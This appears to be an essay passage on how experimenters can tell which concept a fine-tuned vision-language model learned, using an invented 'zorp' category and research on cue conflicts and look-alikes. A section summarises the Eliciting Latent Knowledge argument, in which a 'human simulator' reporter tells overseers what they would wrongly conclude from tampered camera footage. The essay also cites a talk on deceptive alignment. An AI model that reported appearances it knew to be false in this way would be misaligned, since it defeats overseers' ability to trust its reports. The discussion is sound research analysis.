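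Facts learned through fine-tuning can also be harder for a model to use in a new form than facts given in its prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same facts either in its prompt or through fine-tuning. In one dataset, the training sentences named a fictional celebrity and then described them, and the test gave the description and asked for the name. The model was almost always right with the facts in its prompt, but its accuracy was close to zero after fine-tuning because it always chose names that had been the answer to another training example.

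Fine-tuning did better when the facts formed part of a larger structure. Lampinen and colleagues built such a structure from 110 real categories and replaced the words with invented ones, so that dogs became "gruds" and mammals became "abmes". Fine-tuning alone gave some correct reversals, though fewer than prompting. The fine-tuned model improved further when the training set also included conclusions that a model had drawn from the data in its prompt.

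These tests used only text, but a VLM fine-tuned on "Is this a zorp?" could have a similar problem when asked to pick the zorp out of four pictures. It might have learned to use the concept only when answering the question it was trained on, so its failure would not show that the concept itself was narrow.

Fine-tuning may also reduce the differences between models. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) taught text models the patterns of artificial languages. Models of different sizes and families reached similar proficiency after fine-tuning but varied widely when they learned from the prompt. Fine-tuned models also did better than prompted ones on new strings from the language they were trained on.

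### Concepts withheld from the encoder

Boppana and colleagues directly tested how much a VLM's earlier visual training limits what fine-tuning can add. They used 105 classes, one for each combination of five shapes, seven colours and three sizes, with 600 images per class. They trained four encoders from scratch, withholding none, two, four or eight of the fifteen shapes, colours and sizes. The encoder with eight withheld saw only nine combinations, made from three shapes, three colours and one size. Fine-tuning then included all 105 classes.

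As more properties were withheld, accuracy after fine-tuning fell slightly on the classes the encoder had been trained on and sharply on the withheld classes. The paper shows the sharp drop in graphs, without numbers. All four VLMs had the same amount of fine-tuning data, so this data did not make up for the gap in the encoder's training. Unfreezing the encoder helped only partly.

Part of the drop may come from the fine-tuning questions rather than the encoder. For familiar properties, the fine-tuning data included seven kinds of question, such as "What color is this?" and "Is this shape red?". For withheld properties, it included only "What is this?", with a full description as the answer. A model that failed to name a withheld colour might have recognized it but never learned to give it as an answer to "What color is this?".

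The VLM also made errors on every colour its encoder had learned, while the encoder alone always chose a class of the right colour. Boppana and colleagues attribute this to combinations of features that the encoder had not seen in training. For example, one encoder had trained on small black squares but not on small black triangles. The VLM therefore could not reliably name a concept just because its encoder had learned it.

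For each pair of classes, they also counted the properties the two shared and measured the distance between their average activations. The two measures hardly corresponded when the encoder was frozen, but when it was trainable, classes that shared more properties tended to have closer average activations.

The paper is inconsistent about what this means for generalization. Its abstract states that the geometry correlates better with the ability to generalize when the encoder is trainable, but its introduction states that the ability to generalize does not correlate with where concepts lie. The results fit the introduction better. Training the encoder improved both accuracy and geometry, but withholding fewer properties improved accuracy without making the geometry clearer. Clusters also looked no different in models that generalized better. Experimenters therefore can't assume that a model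 will label new zorps correctly because its activations group zorps neatly.

### A new concept or only a new name

In some of Boppana and colleagues' plots, images of orange, purple and medium-sized shapes occupied their own regions of the encoder's activation space, even though the encoder had never been trained on those properties. When an encoder already makes such a distinction, fine-tuning only has to attach a name to it. Otherwise, fine-tuning has to create the distinction first.

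Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducible Vision-Language Models Meet Concepts Out of Pre-Training*, tested how well models like CLIP can distinguish images of concepts whose names were absent from their training data. They collected images of 674 concepts whose names appear nowhere in a training set of 400 million captioned images, and of 324 concepts whose names do appear there. The concepts covered nine areas, including plants, food, clothing and landmarks. The researchers grouped the images by the image encoder's output alone, without using any names. The groups matched the real categories with an average accuracy of 63% for concepts whose names were absent and 68% for the others. The gap was nearly 14 points for clothing, but for Pokémon the concepts with absent names did slightly better.

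The encoder could therefore tell most of these things apart almost as well without ever having had their names. But when the researchers asked the model to match images to names, its accuracy on the unnamed concepts was far lower. The model computes the probability of a name $y$ for an image $I$ as

$$P(y \mid I) = \frac{\exp\big(\cos(f(I),\, g(e_y))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(\cos(f(I),\, g(e_{y'}))/\tau\big)},$$

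where $f$ is the image encoder, $g$ is the text encoder, $e_y$ is the vector for the name and $\tau$ is a constant. Nothing in training had adjusted $e_y$ for a name that never occurred. Chen and colleagues' remedy, name-tuning, changes only these vectors and freezes both encoders. An earlier paper, *Learning to Name Classes for Vision and Language Models* (2023), had found that learning only the names, from 16 images per category, could improve accuracy as much as learning the words around them.

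Name-tuning can't change which images the encoder represents as similar. Between any two names, the model picks the one whose text vector is closer to the image vector, so the boundary between them is a flat surface through the encoder's existing space. Name-tuning can therefore succeed only if the encoder already represents the categories in a way that lets a flat surface separate them.

The experimenter could try the same with a zorp by freezing a copy of the VLM and training only the vector for the word "zorp". If this copy labels the training images perfectly and agrees with the ordinary fine-tuned model on the fourteen combinations that neither was trained on, fine-tuning probably did little more than attach a name to a concept the model already had. Comparing the model's features before and after fine-tuning would be a more direct check.

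Chen and colleagues checked only the names in the captions, so their results don't rule out that the encoder had seen the objects. A picture of a rare garment, for example, might have been in the training set with the caption "woman at a wedding". *Seeing Before Naming* (2026) likewise treats an audit of what pre-training covered as separate from a test of how well a model generalizes to new data.

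A language model has knowledge about familiar names that it lacks for invented ones. Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, joined a language model to an image encoder trained without text. They froze both and trained only the connector, using questions such as "Is there a koala in this image?" In the strictest version, no training question contained any of 53 broader terms, such as "animal" or "bird". The VLM still recognized these broader categories in new images at above-chance rates. Performance was close to chance when the language model's weights were random, so the knowledge that koalas are animals must have come from text.

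Then they gave the images false labels. When they shuffled labels among all categories, so that "crow" might go with kayaks and "cardinal" with hummus, the VLM could no longer identify birds better than chance. When they shuffled labels only within a category, so that "crow" went with penguins, it did about as well as with the true labels. A language model that applied the rule "if it is a crow, it is a bird" would have done equally well in both cases.

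The difference was in how similar the images within a category looked, with an average cosine similarity of 0.27 for the true categories and 0.12 after the wider shuffle. In a smaller experiment, Xu and colleagues swapped whole categories, giving the names of birds to school supplies and the reverse, so the images in each category still resembled one another. The VLM apparently learned to treat school supplies as birds. It scored 51.5 on the broader terms, against 57.5 without the swap and 34.7 for chance. The difference between 51.5 and 57.5 was not statistically significant.

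The language model has no comparable knowledge about zorps. If a fine-tuned VLM treats them as plants, it must have got this from their appearance or from a familiar word, such as "clover", that it treats as a synonym. The shuffling results also suggest caution with a category such as "three-lobed or blue", whose members can look very different. The model may learn to label the members correctly without forming a single concept that it can attach further knowledge to.

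### When two cues are each sufficient

Each of the zorp's four cues identifies the category in training, so the model could ignore three of them. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, examined a similar case in a robot policy, a model related to a VLM that produces movements from a camera image and a written instruction. They fine-tuned it with LoRA on ten tasks set in the same scene, so only the instruction identified the task. In one copy of the training data, they painted a coloured square in a corner of every image, using a different colour for each task, so that the square alone was enough to identify the task.

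The policy didn't learn to use the square. When the square and the instruction indicated different tasks, the policy followed the instruction in 92% of trials, compared with 93% for a control policy trained without squares. When the instruction was gibberish or missing, the policy completed the task indicated by the square in only 7 to 8% of trials, compared with 3 to 6% for the control.

Xie and Alanwar had expected the square to weaken the policy's use of the instruction. Their explanation is that the base model had already learned to follow instructions, and that doing so fitted the fine-tuning data, which left little for the square to improve. They compare this to the Stroop effect, in which a fluent reader is slower to name the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in green.

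The small classifier from earlier shows how a head start for one cue can last through fine-tuning. Suppose its log-odds of answering "yes" are $w_s e_s + w_c e_c$, where $e_s$ and $e_c$ are +1 or −1 for shape and colour. Before fine-tuning, $w_s = 3$ and $w_c = 0$, so the classifier already gives the right answer a probability of 95%. The cues always agree in training, so both weights grow by the same amount. To reach 99%, the weights must sum to about 4.6, so each must grow by about 0.8. On an image where shape indicates "yes" and colour indicates "no", the log-odds are then $3.8 - 0.8 = 3$, the same as before fine-tuning, so the classifier still follows shape.

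When shape starts at 3, making colour a stronger cue would not change the outcome, because colour could contribute at most the missing 1.6. But if shape starts at only 0.5 and colour has twice the strength, colour's contribution grows four times as fast. By the time the classifier reaches 99%, shape contributes about 1.3 and colour about 3.3. On a conflicting image, the classifier then follows colour with a probability of 88%.

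A word like "zorp" has no link to any cue before fine-tuning, so no cue starts with that kind of advantage. But the model may represent some cues more strongly than others. The result with the coloured square therefore doesn't mean that a VLM would ignore a conspicuous background when learning about zorps. The percentages alone would also fit a square that was too faint for the policy to use.

The same type of policy behaved very differently on another set of tasks, where the layout of objects identified the task. It carried out an instruction that conflicted with the layout in only 0 to 1% of trials. Xie and Alanwar suggest that the encoder already represented the layout well. A second policy with a different training recipe carried out the conflicting instruction in 28% of these trials, completed the task that matched the layout in 30%, and completed neither in 42%. The data alone therefore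 did not determine which cue a policy followed.

Park and colleagues found that an early advantage can also disappear quickly. They trained two kinds of image classifier from scratch on small photographs of ten kinds of object, each photograph overlaid with an artificial texture. They varied how often the texture matched the object during this early training, then fine-tuned the classifiers on images in which it always matched. The table shows how the classifiers labeled images in which object and texture conflicted.

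| How often texture matched in early training | Object answers before fine-tuning | Texture answers before fine-tuning | Object answers after one pass | Texture answers after one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 30.5% | 6.8% | 4.7% | 82.7% |
| 50% | 15.4% | 55.8% | 0.6% | 98.1% |
| 75% | 8.8% | 74.7% | 0.2% | 99.4% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

One pass through the fine-tuning data was enough to make texture dominant in every group. After 48 passes, all the classifiers chose the texture every time.

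The head-start calculation suggests how both this result and the robot result, which looks like its opposite, could happen. The robot policy could already follow its instructions well, whereas even the best of Park and colleagues' classifiers identified the object in only 30.5% of conflicting images, so using texture could still reduce the loss a great deal. The texture also covered the picture, while the square occupied a corner. Neither experiment tested which of these differences mattered.

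Good visual features did not prevent the problem either. Park and colleagues fitted simple classifiers to seven frozen image representations, some from large pretrained encoders. When texture always matched the object in the fitting data, the classifiers named the object in 11% of images where the two conflicted and the texture in 86%. When texture matched in only 75% of the data, the figures were 45% and 29%. Blurring or otherwise degrading the images while texture still always matched did not help, and the classifiers named the object in only 6% of cases. To teach a model shape, keeping exceptions to the other cues in the fine-tuning data is likely to help more than degrading the images.

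### Does colour always beat shape?

*How likely is deceptive alignment?*, an edited talk about AI systems that behave well in training for their own reasons, describes a puzzle much like the zorp. A model learns to separate blue objects of one shape from red objects of another, and is then tested with the colours swapped. According to the talk, the model "always learns to generalize based on color", because a colour detector is simpler than a shape detector and easier to build by gradient descent.

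A reader replied that the training data explain this better. Developers often train image classifiers on small random crops of each picture. A crop can break up an object's outline but leaves its texture, so the classifier has to use texture. The reader argued that networks reliably learn shape when the crops keep more of the object. The speaker answered that data and inductive bias can't be separated this way, because a network could learn almost anything if only one of them were fixed.

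The speaker is right that both matter, but if the data can change which cue is easier to learn, then colour wins only under certain conditions, not always. Allen and colleagues' prompted VLMs generalized more by shape than by colour overall. Chan and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter text model preferred colour when neither feature was more informative. A small crop of a zorp can leave out its three lobes but still show its blue, so the experimenter should check whether her fine-tuning software crops the images.

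*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) investigates a well-known case in which agents seemed to prefer colour to shape. Di Langosco and colleagues had trained agents with rewards to reach a yellow line in a maze. When the maze instead contained a red line and a yellow gem, the agents went for the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek noticed that shrinking the images for the agents had made the line invisible about half the time, but the gem only about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze without this flaw and trained over 1,000 agents.

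One experiment used 100 agents trained identically except for the random seed, which set the starting weights and the training mazes. Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, though several had no preference. When the line was green, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem.

The likely explanation is that yellow in these images is a mixture of the red and green channels, so an agent can find a yellow line using either one. An agent that relies on the green channel can detect a yellow gem but not a red line, so it appears to prefer colour to shape. When the line is green, the same agent can detect both objects and may choose the line, so it appears to prefer shape. An agent that relies on the red channel would show the reverse pattern.

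When Ramanauskas and Şimşek removed the background textures, an agent's choice between a green and a red line explained 56% of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line, so the channels explain much of the behaviour but not all of it. The researchers also trained another 100 agents on a red line against black, where only one channel was useful. These agents still split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, which the researchers could not explain.

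Neither "colour" nor "shape" describes what a green-channel agent learned, and a test with only one pair of colours would not have revealed this. An experimenter testing zorps should therefore also test the model on green, yellow and purple three-lobed objects before concluding that it learned "blue".

A VLM probably varies less between seeds than these agents, since every fine-tuning run begins with the same pretrained weights. But *How likely is deceptive alignment?* cites an experiment with BERT, an older language model, in which some copies fine-tuned on the same data generalized almost identically and others completely differently. If one run in five produces a zorp model that uses the background, three runs have a 51% chance ($0.8^3$) of missing it and ten runs have an 11% chance. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found some agents with unique behaviour among 512 maze agents trained on a white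 line. An experimenter would need about 1,500 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a result that occurs once in 512 runs.

### How far a fine-tuned skill transfers

What a model learns may apply only to a narrow range of images, even if every run learns the same thing. In *Testing the limits of fine-tuning to improve reasoning in vision language models*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen2-VL with a form of LoRA on 10,000 computer-generated images. Some copies learned to judge whether a tower of coloured blocks would fall. Others learned to judge whether any blocks in a pyramid would fall if a red one were not there.

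The 7-billion-parameter models scored at about chance before fine-tuning and between 61% and 91% afterwards on new images of the kind they had trained on. Models trained on towers of two to four blocks also did better than the untuned model on towers of five to seven, although their accuracy fell as the towers grew. On photographs of real towers with two to four blocks, a model trained this way did better than chance only on the four-block towers.

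No model trained on only one of the two tasks did well on the other. This is surprising for the pyramid models, because working out what happens without the red block requires judging whether the remaining blocks are stable. Models trained on a mixture of the tasks did well on both, so the models had the capacity to learn both. The mixture-trained models also did somewhat better on the photographs.

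The labels also affected transfer. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues trained one model on people's guesses about the same kind of towers, though only 63.5% of those guesses were correct. This model transferred better to the photographs than the model trained on the correct answers. Its agreement with people there was 0.31, compared with 0.10 for the other model, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. People's mistakes may depend on visible properties that computer-generated and real towers share, though the experiment did not test this.

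Fine-tuning sometimes transfers better. Shahgir and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-2B and Gemma3-4B to find matching shapes among random curves, and the models also got better at matching mazes, which were not in the fine-tuning data. Comparing two shapes may be a more general skill than judging a tower, because the model can do it without knowing what the shapes are. Naming a zorp is less general in this respect, because the model has to compare the picture with something stored in its weights.

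If the training zorps are computer drawings, the experimenter should first test the model on photographs of 1111 and 0000, in which all four cues still agree. A model that rejects a photographed 1111 may have learned something about the drawing style, or its skill may not extend to photographs. Either way, its "no" to a photographed 1100 would not be evidence about which of the four cues it uses.

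## Being the object, looking like it, and being labelled as it

Suppose the model handles photographs as well as drawings, accepting every 1111 and rejecting every 0000. Its "yes" could still track any of three things:

- **Kind:** the object in the picture is a zorp.
- **Appearance:** the object looks like a zorp.
- **Labeller:** the people who wrote the training labels would call it a zorp if they saw this picture.

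For most photographs the answers are the same, but they differ for a brass ring polished to look like gold. A hurried labeller would call the ring gold, while one who noticed a green stain on the wearer's finger might not.

Crossing the visible cues can't separate these candidates. Suppose the experimenter defines a zorp as a three-lobed object. In all sixteen kinds of image, the three-lobed objects also look three-lobed, and a competent labeller calls them three-lobed. The same goes for "blue" and for every conjunction and disjunction. Each of the 26 descriptions on her earlier list therefore has three versions, which makes 78 candidates, but her eight test images still separate them into only 26 groups. To split a group, she has to vary either a fact about the object that its general look doesn't reveal or how likely labellers are to mislabel it.

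A VLM has only the picture, so a model that has learned the kind can at most use the picture's evidence about the kind, even when that evidence contradicts the object's general look.

### Categories that depend on a hidden fact

Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, imagined a planet called Twin Earth, like Earth except that its lakes and rain consist of another liquid, whose long chemical formula is abbreviated XYZ. Nobody can distinguish this liquid from water under normal conditions. In 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry, an Earth speaker and his exact duplicate on Twin Earth could have had all the same beliefs about what they each called "water". Putnam held that their words nevertheless had different extensions (a word's extension is the set of things it is true of). The Earth speaker's word applied to H₂O and his duplicate's to XYZ.

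He explains that people fix the meaning of such a word by pointing at samples. Someone who points at a glass and says "this is water" means that anything is water if it is the same liquid as most of what people around here call water. It may take a lot of science to find out whether two liquids are the same. Speakers in 1750 who called a glass of XYZ "water" would have been wrong, even though none of them could have detected the mistake.

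Most speakers don't need to be able to detect such mistakes. People buy and wear gold without being able to identify it, and rely on experts when in doubt. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour. It is also why the labeller candidate differs from the kind candidate, since what an ordinary customer would call gold depends on the customer and may not be gold.

Fine-tuning on labelled pictures resembles teaching a word by pointing at samples. On Putnam's account, "zorp" would apply to anything of the same kind as the training zorps, but not to a look-alike of another kind.

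Ordinary speakers are less decided about this than Putnam was. Tobia, Newman and Knobe, in *Water is and is not H2O*, gave people the Twin Earth story and three possible answers. Of those who passed two comprehension checks, 25% chose "not water", 21% chose "water", and 54% chose a statement that it is water in one sense but ultimately not in another. Some may have chosen the third answer because they were unsure, but when another group rated the two halves of that statement separately, across stories about water, gold and tigers, average agreement with each half was slightly above the middle of the scale. An experimenter who asks labellers whether an imitation is a zorp should expect them to disagree unless she tells them which sense she means.

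The psychologist Frank Keil studied when people start to look past appearances in deciding what something is. In one of his stories, retold by JoVE, a raccoon is altered step by step until it looks just like a skunk, and implanted glands make it smell like one. Keil asked children which animal it now was, and he told similar stories about artefacts. Asplin (1998), in *Children's and adults' ability to generalize properties to novel objects*, estimated the results from Keil's graphs, on a scale where 1 means that the thing has changed kind and 3 means that it has not. The average for animals and other natural kinds rose from 1.75 among kindergartners to 2.8 among fourth-graders, while the average for artefacts stayed between 1.2 and 1.4. Kelemen and Carey (2007) report that adults did not count an animal as a skunk if its looks and behaviour came from plastic surgery, or if its parents and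 babies were not skunks.

Asplin repeated Keil's study with a fixed script instead of open interviews in which the interviewer challenged the children's answers. The same pattern appeared but was much weaker. Even adults averaged only 1.78 for familiar animals and plants, while everyone finally decided that the artefacts had changed. Scores were higher when participants were asked about offspring, at 2.27 for adults. Eight of the 45 participants consistently answered that the animal had become the new kind, such as a skunk, but would have babies of its original kind. So people may answer "What is it?" by judging appearance even when they also have beliefs about the hidden kind. A VLM's answer to "Is this a zorp?" could be incomplete in the same way.

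### Does a made-up category have a hidden nature?

Water had a chemical structure before anyone investigated it, and raccoons are born to other raccoons, but a zorp has only the properties the experimenter gave it. If she just drew some blue three-lobed shapes and called them zorps, nothing else determines which things are really zorps, so it makes little sense to ask whether the model learned the kind or the appearance.

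The objection has support from philosophy and psychology. *Twin Earth, Dry Earth, and Knowing the Width of Water* includes among its conditions for the Twin Earth argument that the word must be meant to express a natural kind concept. The question "Is this a zorp?" doesn't indicate that "zorp" is such a word. Keil's findings on artefacts suggest that a model that takes zorps for ornaments may have no reason to look beyond their visible properties.

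Pothos, Hahn and Prat-Sala (2009), in *Similarity chains in the transformational paradigm*, compared invented creatures with real ones. Some participants saw drawings of aliens called Tristals, made of simple geometric shapes, before and after contamination completely changed them. Participants who also saw a halfway stage were more likely to say that the creatures were still Tristals, as expected if they were judging by similarity. Other participants read about crows whose descendants changed after a toxic accident. They were less likely to say that the animals were still crows if the change was gradual. Pothos and colleagues' explanation is that people think of crows as having an inner essence, which changes slowly through evolution, but have no idea what the essence of a Tristal might be.

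The comparison is imperfect, because participants saw the aliens but only read about the crows. In a pilot with pictures of a crow turning into another animal, 64 of 71 participants said it was no longer the same, whether or not they had seen halfway stages. Still, the experiments give some reason to expect that people labelling zorps will go by looks unless told otherwise. Asplin met a more basic problem when she piloted invented animals assembled from parts of other pictures. A child's first reaction was "That's not real!", so she switched to real but obscure species.

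The experimenter can answer the objection by choosing a hidden fact that makes something a zorp, such as a certain mark on its back. A zorp's nature would then explain less than water's does, because the mark doesn't cause the object's shape or colour in the way that chemical structure makes water liquid and clear. But the mark would still determine whether an object is a zorp, whether or not it looks like one.

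### Real objects and look-alikes

*Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference* (Cohen, Fetaya and Rosenfeld, 2025) tests whether CLIP, the caption-matching encoder, can distinguish a thing from its look-alike without fine-tuning. Its dataset, RoLA ("real or look-alike"), contains about 1,200 images in 16 familiar categories, such as cats, spiders and cars. About 500 show the real thing, and the other 700 show toys, statues, drawings, or chance resemblances of the sort people see in clouds.

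Their baseline compared each image with two phrases, such as "A photo of a real cat" and "An image of an object that looks like a cat", and chose the phrase whose vector was closer to the image's. It was right 81% of the time with the best pair of phrases and 58% with the worst, which is about the same as answering "look-alike" every time.

They then ignored the phrases and looked for the difference in the image vectors themselves. For each category $k$ they subtracted the average vector of the real images from that of the look-alikes, and to test one category they averaged these differences over the other fifteen:

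$$d_k = \bar e_{\text{lookalike},k} - \bar e_{\text{real},k}, \qquad \hat d^{(-k)} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i\neq k} d_i .$$

An image counts as a look-alike if its similarity to $\hat d^{(-k)}$ exceeds a threshold. This direction alone classified 87.8% of the images correctly. The direction used to test cats was computed without any images of cats, so CLIP must represent something that toy cats share with toy cars and drawings of spiders. Combining the direction with a single phrase raised the best accuracy to about 95%. Cohen and colleagues tried several thresholds and mixtures and reported the best results, so accuracy on new images would probably be somewhat lower.

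The direction also improved image searches. In searches of 12 million captioned images for "a photo of a real" cat, dog and so on, human judges accepted 66% of the top five results. Shifting the search vector away from look-alikes raised this to 83%. When the search phrase was only the object's name, the shift raised the figure from 23% to 78%. CLIP's encoder evidently distinguishes real things from look-alikes better than its response to ordinary phrases suggests.

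A VLM with an encoder like CLIP therefore probably has the visual information to treat a clay zorp differently from a real one. It may not use that information when it answers "Is this a zorp?", and its answer would be hard to interpret. A "yes" to a clay zorp could come from a model that goes by appearance, or from one that has learned the kind but also applies the name to likenesses, as people do when they call a toy cat a cat. A "no" could come from a model that has learned the kind, or from one that goes by appearance but requires a close match, since clay doesn't look quite like the training zorps.

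Images like RoLA's also cannot distinguish a model that detects real cats from one that predicts what people would call a cat. Cohen and colleagues chose their images by hand, so people can presumably recognize the look-alikes as look-alikes, and the two models would get the same score.

### Reporting the facts or predicting the labeller

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the labeller problem in an imagined security system called the SmartVault, where an AI protects a diamond by choosing among complicated sequences of actions. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes in camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. Some sequences might lead to footage of a diamond safely on its pedestal because somebody has tampered with the camera. To predict that footage accurately, the predictor must somehow represent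 the tampering, although a person watching the footage would see nothing wrong.

The obvious remedy is to train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The reporter can use the predictor's internal computations. People supply the training answers, but only for situations simple enough that they are sure to be right. Two very different reporters would fit those answers:

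- The **direct translator** takes what the predictor has worked out about the room and puts it into human terms.
- The **human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that as its answer.

As long as people are right, both reporters give the same answers, so they have the same training loss. They differ only when someone tampers with the camera in a way that people can't detect, in which case the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". Christiano and colleagues write that it isn't obvious which one gradient descent would find. If the people who label the training data ever make mistakes, the human simulator has a lower training loss because it reproduces them.

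They also consider getting better labels by having someone operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then write the labels herself, since she knows what she did. These labels would penalize a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer. But a reporter that imitates an ideal observer, who checks for every trick a person could think of, would match the labels and still fail on a trick that depends on physics no person understands.

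These arguments concern imagined systems. Christiano and colleagues look for any case in which a training method could fail, and don't estimate how often it would. The comparison with a VLM is also imperfect, because the SmartVault's predictor has to represent tampering to predict well, while a model can be fine-tuned on zorps without representing the back of an object it sees from the front. An experimenter who wants to tell whether a model has learned the kind or the labeller's judgement must first check that the model can detect the hidden fact.

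### A zorp with a hidden mark

Suppose the experimenter redefines a zorp as an object with a white ring stamped on its back. No object has a ring on its front. She photographs every training object from behind, with a small mirror on the far side that reflects the blank front. As before, the zorps are blue, striped and three-lobed and sit on wood, while the non-zorps are red, plain and square and sit on grass.

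She tells her labellers about the ring. They work fast and never check the mirror. They answer "yes" if they see a ring on the object itself and "no" otherwise. They therefore label all the training images correctly, but would mislabel any zorp photographed from the front.

For the test, she turns some objects around so that the mirror shows their backs. She also makes objects whose look and ring don't match. In the table, "appearance" means resemblance to the training zorps in the four original cues.

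| Test image | Kind | Appearance | Labeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square from behind, ring on its back | Yes | No | Yes |
| Red square from the front, ring visible in the mirror | Yes | No | No |
| Blue three-lobed object from behind, no ring | No | Yes | No |
| Blue three-lobed object from the front, ring visible in the mirror | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of the three candidates fits a different pair of answers about the two red squares. Two "yes" answers fit the kind, two "no" answers fit the appearance, and a "yes" followed by a "no" fits the labeller. Each result also has other possible explanations.

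A model that calls an object a zorp when the ring is directly visible, but not when the ring shows only in a mirror, may be unable to make out the reflection. The experimenter can check by asking it, in a separate prompt, whether the object has a ring on its back. If it can't tell, she needs a bigger mirror. If it answers "yes" but still says the object is not a zorp, it may be predicting the labellers, or it may have learned a visual rule, "a ring on the side facing the camera". To separate these explanations, she could photograph some zorps from behind with the ring in deep shadow, and keep the pictures in which real labellers miss the ring but the model reports it when asked. A model using the visual rule would call these objects zorps, while one predicting the labellers would not. Even if the model calls them zorps, it might be predicting a more attentive person, because the training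 labels contained no errors from which it could learn what the real labellers overlook.

If the model accepts both red squares, it may have learned "a ring anywhere in the picture". She can check this by painting a ring on the table, or by placing a second object so that the mirror shows its ringed back next to the bare back of the first. She can also use different evidence, such as a lump of clay imprinted with the object's back, placed beside the object as seen from the front. A model that gives the right answer with mirrors, clay and misleading rings is unlikely to be using a simple visual cue.

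The model could still be predicting a labeller who checks everything, like the ideal observer in Christiano and colleagues' argument. Such a labeller's answers match the object's real kind wherever a person could work it out. To tell whether the model is tracking the kind or predicting this labeller, the experimenter would need evidence that the model can use and people can't. For example, a ring on the back could make the front of the object brighter by an amount too small for people to see. The model would first have to learn what the brightness means. She could teach it with front views and the question "Is there a ring on the back?", without using the word "zorp". If the model then called the slightly brighter objects zorps, it would be using evidence that no human labeller could see.

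Rejecting both red squares is consistent with the appearance candidate, but also with a conjunction such as "three-lobed, with a ring". The blue objects in the table distinguish these. A model that uses only the four original cues accepts both blue objects, while one that also requires the ring rejects the first and, if it can use the mirror, accepts the second. The model may also have ignored the ring only because the original cues were easier to learn. The experimenter can prevent this by adding correctly labelled photographs, taken from behind, of ringed red squares and ringless blue three-lobed objects to the training set. These examples rule out the appearance candidate but still do not distinguish between the kind and labeller candidates.

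Front views without a mirror don't help to separate kind from appearance, because they give no direct evidence of whether the object has a ring. A model that had learned the kind would have to guess. Every blue three-lobed object in the original training set had a ring, so "yes" would be a sensible guess, but a model that had learned only the appearance would also answer "yes".

The test depends on keeping the labellers' mistakes out of the training set. Suppose 2% of the training images show a zorp from the front, with its ring visible in the mirror, and are wrongly labelled "no". A model that gives the true answer a probability of 99% on every image has an average loss of about 0.10. A model that gives the labellers' answer the same probability has a loss of about 0.01, so training favours the second model. Random slips would not teach a model to reproduce the labellers' mistakes, because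 it could not predict them from the picture.

The experimenter stamped the rings, so she could avoid such mistakes by writing the labels herself. She could then include mirror images in training with the label "yes", which would penalize a model for imitating a hurried labeller. But a model trained on mirror images might learn only that a ring in a mirror counts, so she would have to reserve the clay impressions, or some other evidence, for the test.

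## Asking the model to describe what it learned

In all the tests so far, the model labels pictures and the experimenter works out the concept from the labels. A VLM also writes text, so she can ask it, "What is a zorp?" An image classifier with no language part can't answer, because it only outputs a score for each class. The VLM's answer might mention a property that she left off her list.

### Where a fluent answer can come from

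Suppose the fine-tuned model replies, "A zorp is a blue, three-lobed object with stripes, usually on a wooden table." This accurately describes the training zorps. But if the prompt included a picture of a zorp, the model may only have described the picture, which the untuned model could also do, so the experimenter should ask without one. Even then, the answer may summarize the training images, and a summary would list all four cues whether or not the model uses them to recognize zorps.

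Asking the model to describe a zorp reverses the direction of its training, because it must go from a name to a description instead of from a picture to "yes" or "no". Lampinen and colleagues found that fine-tuned models can fail at such reversals, so a poor description is weak evidence that the model has no clear concept of a zorp. A model trained only on one-word answers may also just reply "yes".

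Some concepts are hard to put into words. Shahgir and colleagues argue that VLMs tend to name what is in a picture and then reason with the names. When a shape has no clear name, the models produce approximate and often invented descriptions. A model that had learned to recognize an irregular outline, which is harder to describe than "three-lobed", might therefore sort the pictures correctly and still describe the outline badly.

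A model may state a rule correctly even when the rule has no effect on its answers. For example, the models that Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues prompted stated a rule but seldom followed it.

One control is to show an untuned copy of the model some of the labeled training pictures and ask it to guess what a zorp is. If it gives the same description, an observer could have guessed the fine-tuned model's answer from the pictures. The description may still be right, but it needs other evidence.

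### The plug-in test

The plug-in test provides such evidence by checking whether a description reproduces the model's answers. For the zorp it has five steps:

1. Ask the fine-tuned model what a zorp is, without a picture and in several wordings.
2. Rewrite each answer as an instruction that leaves out the word "zorp", such as "Answer yes if the picture shows a blue, three-lobed object with stripes, and otherwise answer no."
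3. Give the instruction to a judge that never saw the training images, either an untuned copy of the VLM or a person.
4. Show the judge and the fine-tuned model the same new images, including images on which the candidate descriptions disagree.
5. Count how often the two give the same answer.

Suppose the model actually classifies by colour alone. On new images of 1111 and 0000, the judge and the model agree every time, so a test on those images would seem to confirm the description. Then the experimenter shows them 0100, a plain blue square on grass. The judge answers "no" because the object is neither three-lobed nor striped, but the model answers "yes". The description was true of every training zorp, but it is not the rule the model uses.

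The judge accepts only 1110 and 1111 of the 16 combinations, while the model accepts all eight blue kinds. They agree on 10 combinations, only two more than if the judge had answered "no" to everything. A judge given the instruction "Answer yes if the object is blue" would agree with the model on all 16.

The instruction above leaves out "usually on a wooden table" because it isn't clear whether "usually" makes the table a requirement. The experimenter can test the instruction with and without that phrase. The judge also has to be able to detect every cue, which the experimenter has already checked for the untuned VLM. As with any match in behaviour, a description that passes predicts the model's answers on the images tested but may not describe how the model reaches them.

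### A new word in a frozen model

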